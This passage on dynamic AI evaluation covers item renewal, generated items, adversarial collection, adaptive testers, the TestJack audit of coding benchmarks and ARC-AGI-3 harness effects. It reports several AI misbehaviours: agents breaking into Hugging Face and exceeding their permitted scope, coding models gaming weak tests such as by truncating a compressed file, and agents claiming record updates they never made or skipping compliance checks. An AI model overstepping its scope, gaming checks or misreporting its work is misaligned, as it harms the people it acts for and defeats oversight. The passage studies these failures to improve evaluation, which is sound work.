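A written rule covers only the failures that somebody has thought of, and a fixed suite has a similar limit, because its designers choose every item in advance. Dynamic evaluation means renewing, generating or choosing items during the evaluation. Evaluators do this in four main ways:

- Renewal: they replace the items from time to time.
- Generation: a program produces new items from a template, often with adjustable length or difficulty.
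- Adversarial collection: people gather items on which current models fail.
- Adaptive testing: a person or a model chooses each test in the light of earlier answers.

### Renewing the items

Suppose the company tries 50 versions of its purchasing agent on the same 400 invoices and keeps one that handles them all correctly. If every version has a true failure rate of 1%, each has a 1.8% chance of passing. If the versions also fail independently of each other, the chance that at least one passes is about 60%. The company would then claim that the agent's failure rate is at most 0.75%, when it is actually 1%. The chosen version would probably pass the same suite again, but it would have only a 1.8% chance of handling 400 new invoices without a failure.

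Renewing the test items removes both this kind of error and contamination by the old items. Each sample may still be too small and each run too short, but the company can combine samples over time. If it draws 400 new invoices a month from those it receives, eight months without a failure give it 3,200 items, more than the 2,995 it needs to claim a failure rate below one in a thousand. It has to restart the count whenever it changes the model.

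New test items may still be too similar to old ones. The ARC-AGI benchmarks, first released in 2019, consist of puzzles whose rules the test-taker has to work out. According to a survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), each of the two later versions addressed weaknesses revealed by progress on the previous one. The official test puzzles were private, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, describes a way around this in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles of the same kind, check the solutions with a program, train the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeat this for millions of puzzles. The model is then very familiar with the type of puzzle, even though it has not seen the private ones.

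The Foundation believes this happened to the first two versions, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the series' colour code in its reasoning (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. This strongly suggests that the model was trained on ARC puzzles, but not that it was trained on millions of generated ones.

The Foundation concludes that private test items should be of a different kind from the public examples. That makes sense for a test of general intelligence, but to support a claim about failure rates, the company needs new items that closely resemble the invoices it will receive.

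### Generating items from a template

Rossiello and Subramaniam (2026), of IBM Research, want evaluators to generate new items for every evaluation. They report that accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K falls sharply when somebody reorders the answers, rephrases a question or adds a distractor, even though the correct answer stays the same. The drop varies a lot. In the studies Fodor cites, adding an irrelevant statement lowered accuracy far more than changing names and numbers did. A generator can produce many such variants, so a model can't pass by memorizing one wording.

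Rossiello and Subramaniam call the weaknesses of static evaluation "structural" and the remaining weaknesses of dynamic evaluation "tractable". They overstate the contrast, because a model can learn patterns in a generator's output, as BERT did with generated logic puzzles.

Generated items are also clustered by template. Under the rough correction for clustering, with ρ at 0.1, unlimited versions of one template count as at most ten independent items. The company's 16 templates therefore count as at most 160, and it would need more templates to bring its upper limit below about 1.9%, however many clean versions it had.

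A more distinctive advantage is that question length can be adjusted. Ibragimov, Jentzen and Kuckuck (2025), in *On the logical skills of large language models*, generated questions about whether certain sets can exist. A question might be whether there are sets A, B and C such that A is a member of B, B of C, and C of A. In standard set theory, a chain of memberships can't lead back to its starting point, so the answer is no. If the memberships form no loop, the answer is yes. A program can check for loops, so it can determine the right answer however many relations a question contains.

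The table shows how often three older models were right when they had to answer "yes" or "no" immediately. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Relations in the question | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.5% | 97.9% | 100.0% |
| 4 | 54.5% | 91.8% | 95.1% |
| 6 | 50.7% | 74.1% | 90.6% |
| 8 | 54.5% | 62.7% | 84.5% |
| 10 | 54.9% | 53.0% | 73.9% |

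Claude 3.5 Haiku did almost as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on questions with two relations, but with ten relations, Haiku was barely better than guessing. We can infer little about current models from these results, because current models usually reason before they answer, but the results do show that a suite with only short questions can miss failures on longer ones.

*INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) tested newer models on a harder kind of generated problem. Each problem contains several small "worlds", each with a few objects, their properties and the relations between them. Some objects carry a label, and the model has to write one logical formula that picks out exactly the labelled objects in every world. The generator keeps a pool of about 1,500 wrong formulas and accepts a new world only if it rules out at least one wrong formula that fitted all the previous worlds, which makes shortcuts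 less likely to work. Grok 4, the best model on the main set of 375 problems, solved 50.7% of them.

Some of the correct formulas were long lists of special cases that happened to fit the worlds in the problem. Batzoglou tested the correct formulas on new worlds, and the compact ones generalized far better. A model that fits every given case may therefore not have found the underlying rule. A generator lets the evaluator check this with cases created after the model answered.

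### Extrapolating to longer chains

If the scorer is right, a failure at length L refutes any claim that covers chains of that length. Success at every length up to L doesn't prove anything about longer chains, just as a search that stops early can't prove safety. To extend the result to longer chains, the evaluator has to add an assumption, the simplest being that the error rate per call stays constant.

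Suppose the company tests its purchasing agent on chains of up to 400 calls and measures an error rate of 0.1% per call throughout. If that rate stays constant, the agent has a 36.8% chance of completing 1,000 calls without a mistake. If the rate doubles after call 400, the chance falls to 20%, and no test of 400 calls would reveal the difference.

Error rates can change abruptly for ordinary technical reasons. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that discarded the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. A test that ends before that point does not measure how the model performs without its early messages. Evaluators should therefore test on both sides of every known threshold, though others may remain unnoticed.

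The set-theory results show that extrapolation can fail badly even over short distances. A straight line through Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy at two and four relations predicts 73.5% at ten, but the model scored 53.0%. For the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same method predicts 51.2%, but the model scored 75.0%. Since the two errors go in opposite directions, no standard correction would have fixed both.

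Showing that an error rate is constant also takes a lot of data. If the evaluator sees about ten mistakes in each stretch of the chain, chance alone moves that number by about three in either direction. A rate that rose by a third from one stretch to the next could easily look constant.

The company can make the assumption safer by completely wiping the agent's state after every 50 calls. A run of 1,000 calls then consists of 20 sessions of a length the company has already tested, and it has to assume only that later sessions involve similar invoices and use the same model.

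### Collecting failures

If a model rarely fails, a random sample of inputs mostly contains cases it already handles well, so a fixed suite of ordinary items misses most of its failures. Adversarial collection targets these rare failures. People search for inputs that the current model gets wrong, developers train the next model on them, and the search begins again.

OpenAI made such a test after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The test checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permitted scope. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards, while its successor GPT-6 Astra never did. This is good evidence of progress on a known failure, at least by the developer's own account, but weaker evidence about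 forms of overreach that don't resemble the incident.

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, worked out how much repeated collection can improve a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes. They assume that developers can always get the error rate down to ε on whatever data they receive. Each round has three steps:

1. Developers train a classifier on the current data.
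2. Annotators find the inputs that it gets wrong.
3. The organisers mix the original data with the errors from every round so far.

At the end, all the classifiers vote. If ε is zero, no classifier repeats an earlier one's mistake. After three rounds, at most one of the three is wrong about any given input, so the majority is always right.

If ε is small but not zero, three rounds reduce the error to the order of ε². Suppose that the original data represent all the inputs of interest and that the organisers mix the data in equal parts. The first classifier is wrong on at most a share ε of inputs. Those errors make up half of the second round's data, so the second classifier, which is wrong on at most a share ε of that data, can repeat at most a share 2ε of them. The two classifiers are therefore wrong together on at most 2ε² of inputs. Adding similar limits for the other two pairs shows that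 the majority vote is wrong on at most 11ε² of inputs, or 0.11% when ε is 1%.

Further rounds may not help. Each round adds a part to the mixture, so the older errors make up a smaller share of it. In a mixture of 100 equal parts, a classifier with a 1% error rate can get one whole part wrong, and so repeat mistakes that earlier classifiers had stopped making. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds, there are cases in which the error never falls below ε²/8.

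With ε at 1%, the limit is one error in 80,000, which would be good enough for many purposes. The theorem shows only that bad cases exist, so the researchers simulated the process on a set of images and a set of sentence pairs. In both, the error levelled off above zero, although a perfect classifier existed.

A more elaborate design adds a second level, in which the organisers run the whole three-round process three times, each time adding the errors of the earlier runs to the data, and then combine the three resulting models by vote. This takes nine rounds of annotation and reduces the error to the order of ε³, compared with ε² for one level. Shirali and colleagues prove that two levels don't guarantee ε⁴, which squaring the error again would give. A third level would take 27 rounds, and the researchers knew of no dynamic benchmark that had run for more than 20.

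Incorrect labels are a bigger practical problem. If annotators label some inputs at random, no classifier can reliably get those right, so they keep showing up as errors and eventually fill a large part of the data. The same can happen when evaluators collect an agent's failures. If the agent fails on 1% of invoices and the scorer wrongly marks 2% of its correct attempts as failures, about two-thirds of the collected failures are actually correct attempts. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified fits this pattern, since most of the tasks that models often failed had flawed tests.

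In this theory, a benchmark succeeds if it leads to better models. But a collection of failures isn't enough for certification, because it isn't a representative sample. Suppose the company's old agent failed on 1% of invoices, and the new one still fails on 30% of those. The new agent's failure rate is then at least 0.3%, but it could be much higher, because the new agent may also fail on invoices the old one handled correctly. To estimate the rate, the company also needs a random sample of invoices.

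### Evaluators that adapt

When a tester bases each question on the previous answer, the result depends on the tester's skill as well as the model. Kaur's discrimination measures that skill for a given procedure. *Pseudointelligence* (Murty, Paradise and Sharma, 2023) makes the evaluator part of the definition of a capability.

The idea comes from cryptography, where a sequence of numbers is pseudorandom to an observer who can't tell it from a truly random one. A coin toss is random enough for a friend who only watches, but it might not be for somebody who can use sensors and a fast computer to predict how the coin will land.

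Murty and colleagues represent a capability as an ideal system μ, which gives an acceptable response to every question. An evaluator e asks a number of questions, each of which may depend on the earlier answers, and then accepts or rejects the system. To compare a model g with the ideal, they use

|Pr(e accepts g) − Pr(e accepts μ)|

The developer and the evaluator each receive their own independent examples of a capability. The developer uses its examples to build a model, and the evaluator uses its examples to build a test. If the test's results for the model and for the ideal differ by at most ε, the evaluator can't distinguish the two at that level. A method of building models is pseudointelligent, relative to a class of evaluators and a set of capabilities, if the test almost always fails to distinguish the model from the ideal for every evaluator in the class and every capability in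 the set.

For the purchasing agent, the ideal system always passes all 400 items. An agent that fails on 1% of invoices passes all of them 1.8% of the time, a difference of 98 percentage points. An agent that fails on 0.01% passes 96% of the time, so with ε at 5%, this evaluator can't distinguish it from a perfect agent, though an evaluator with 100,000 items could. Likewise, an evaluator who sees only windows of 19 calls can't tell apart agents A and B in the database argument.

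A fixed suite is an evaluator whose questions are stored in advance. An evaluator must be trained on independent examples, because one derived directly from the trained model can share that model's mistakes. Murty and colleagues prove nothing about how many examples are needed. Under their framework, a certificate must specify which evaluators it covers, but the framework does not explain how to show that a model would satisfy all of them.

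*Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a way to automate adaptive testing. Experts first write traps, scoring guidelines and audit rules. A language model then uses them in a 50-turn conversation designed to make the agent fail, and several simulated jurors score the record. The study ran ten conversations for each of 47 setups across finance, healthcare and code generation, a total of 23,500 turns. Some agents claimed to have updated a record without calling the tool that does it, and some skipped required compliance checks. A program can confirm both kinds of failure from the log, so these findings don't depend on the jurors' opinions. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, whose software ran the tests.

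Each adaptive conversation counts as only one trial, so the 23,500 turns provide less evidence than 23,500 independent trials would. If the tester failed in all ten conversations for a setup, the upper limit on its success rate would still be 26%, and a better tester might succeed more often.

### Tests written after seeing the answer

*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) adapted the scoring of coding benchmarks to each submission. These benchmarks usually count a task as solved if the model's code passes a fixed set of tests. In one example, the task required a program to produce a smaller compressed file, and the tests checked only the file's length. The model cut the end off a valid file, leaving it short enough to pass but impossible to decompress.

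TestJack uses one language-model agent to look for such faults and another to review its findings. For each submission that passed, the process is:

1. The audit agent turns the task description into a checklist of requirements and marks those that the official tests don't cover.
2. It examines the submitted code for missing behaviour, general defects and attempts to game the tests.
3. It writes a new test for each suspected fault and keeps the test only if the benchmark's reference solution passes and the submission fails.
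4. The review agent checks that the task description really requires what the new test checks.

The reference solution catches many badly written tests. The review agent is necessary because a submission can differ from the reference solution and still do everything the task requires.

| Benchmark | Passing submissions | Share refuted | Success rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
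| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |

Overall, TestJack refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing submissions (34.4%). It refuted more than two-fifths of the passes on DeepSWE, even though DeepSWE's designers had written its tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of older benchmarks.

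The second success rate in the table isn't fully corrected, because TestJack examines only passes and so can lower a score but never raise it. The official tests for SWE-bench Verified also reject some working solutions, so 74.4% may be too low for that benchmark. Anyone can rerun the test behind each refutation, but a language model still judges whether the task required the tested behaviour. GPT-5.5 carried out the audits, including those of some of its own submissions.

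The full audit cost about $26,000, or $9 per passing submission, on the three benchmarks for which Yao and colleagues give costs. They also tried a cheaper version that audits a random sample in depth and runs the resulting tests on every submission for the same task. It cost $4,037 and caught 72.4% of the submissions that the full audit had refuted. However, the full audit had refuted only 49.2% of the submissions that the cheaper version refuted. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to vague task descriptions. The cheaper version therefore can't reliably show whether a particular submission is faulty.

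The comparison still gives a useful estimate of what adaptation adds. When TestJack wrote extra tests from the task alone, it caught only 13.4% of the faulty submissions. Looking at what the models had done raised that to 72.4%. Both figures measure agreement with the full audit, which is assumed to be correct, rather than with an independent judge.

### Interactive environments

ARC-AGI-3 is a fixed suite because the Foundation sets its environments and scoring before it tests a model. But each environment responds to the model's actions, so a run can reach situations that no designer wrote as a test item. This partly solves the problem of suites that always start from a clean state.

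The environments resemble simple video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The model gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by acting. Each environment has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with a human baseline, so blind trial and error scores poorly.

People can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3, while the best models scored below 1% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

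ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference between the Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table shows the scores at each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
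|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July, when retaining reasoning and condensing conversations raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public environments from 13.3% to 38.3%. As the model's developer, OpenAI has an obvious interest in such a finding, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support it.

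Which score to use depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The Standard harness tests every provider's model under the same conditions, so it's better for comparing models. If customers will use the model with its provider's own memory features, the Provider Adapter harness is closer to what they will get. When a low score will be used as evidence of safety, as in a test of dangerous abilities, the evaluator should use the strongest harness that anyone might plausibly build.

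Even the 99.9% supports a fairly narrow claim. ARC Prize notes that its environments have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not consider the result proof of general intelligence. The purchasing agent deals with people who change their minds and suppliers who may lie, and these environments contain nothing similar.

### The case for keeping a suite fixed

Changing a test makes it harder to compare results. Suppose an agent completes 60% of 400 tasks in March and 65% of 400 different tasks in September. The September tasks may have been easier. Even if the two sets are equally hard, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement is about 5 ± 6.7 points, so there may have been no improvement. If the March and September versions of the agent attempt the same 400 tasks and their results differ on 10% of them, the interval narrows to 5 ± 3.1 points, which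 is enough to show that the agent improved on tasks of this kind.

The evaluator could also run the March version on the September tasks, if the old model is still available. Without such a check, readers can easily compare scores that were measured under different conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

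Fixed suites also have a better-developed theory behind them. Developers train models on one part of the data and test them on another, so standard statistical guarantees apply. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that researchers routinely break the conditions for those guarantees, but note that later work has found new support for fixed benchmarks. In one study they cite, Benjamin Recht and colleagues made a new test set for ImageNet, a heavily used collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but models that did better on the old photographs generally did better on the new ones too. The researchers attributed the drop to the models' difficulty with slightly harder photographs rather than to years of reusing the old test set.

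With a fixed suite, an outsider can repeat the test and inspect every item. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified partly because the tasks had stayed the same long enough for people to study them. A newly generated item counts towards a score before anyone has had a chance to study it. The evaluator can make a generated suite reproducible by publishing the program and its random seed, but developers can then train on those exact items. An adaptive conversation is harder to repeat on another model, because different answers lead to different questions.

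Checking new items properly takes money and time. Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation had programs make up to a million random moves in an environment to confirm that random play couldn't complete any level after the first. It also tested about 500 members of the public, who received $115 for each 90-minute session and $5 for every game they completed. Running one model is also expensive. Astra's runs cost $17,000 to $50,000 each.

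An evaluator can keep some of the benefits of both approaches by adding each confirmed failure to a fixed suite. Finding one of TestJack's tests takes a long search, but repeating it takes only a single run. If a red team gets the purchasing agent to pay Northfield, the company can save that case and try it on every later version. Passing it would show that that exact trick no longer works, though a slightly different invoice might still get paid.
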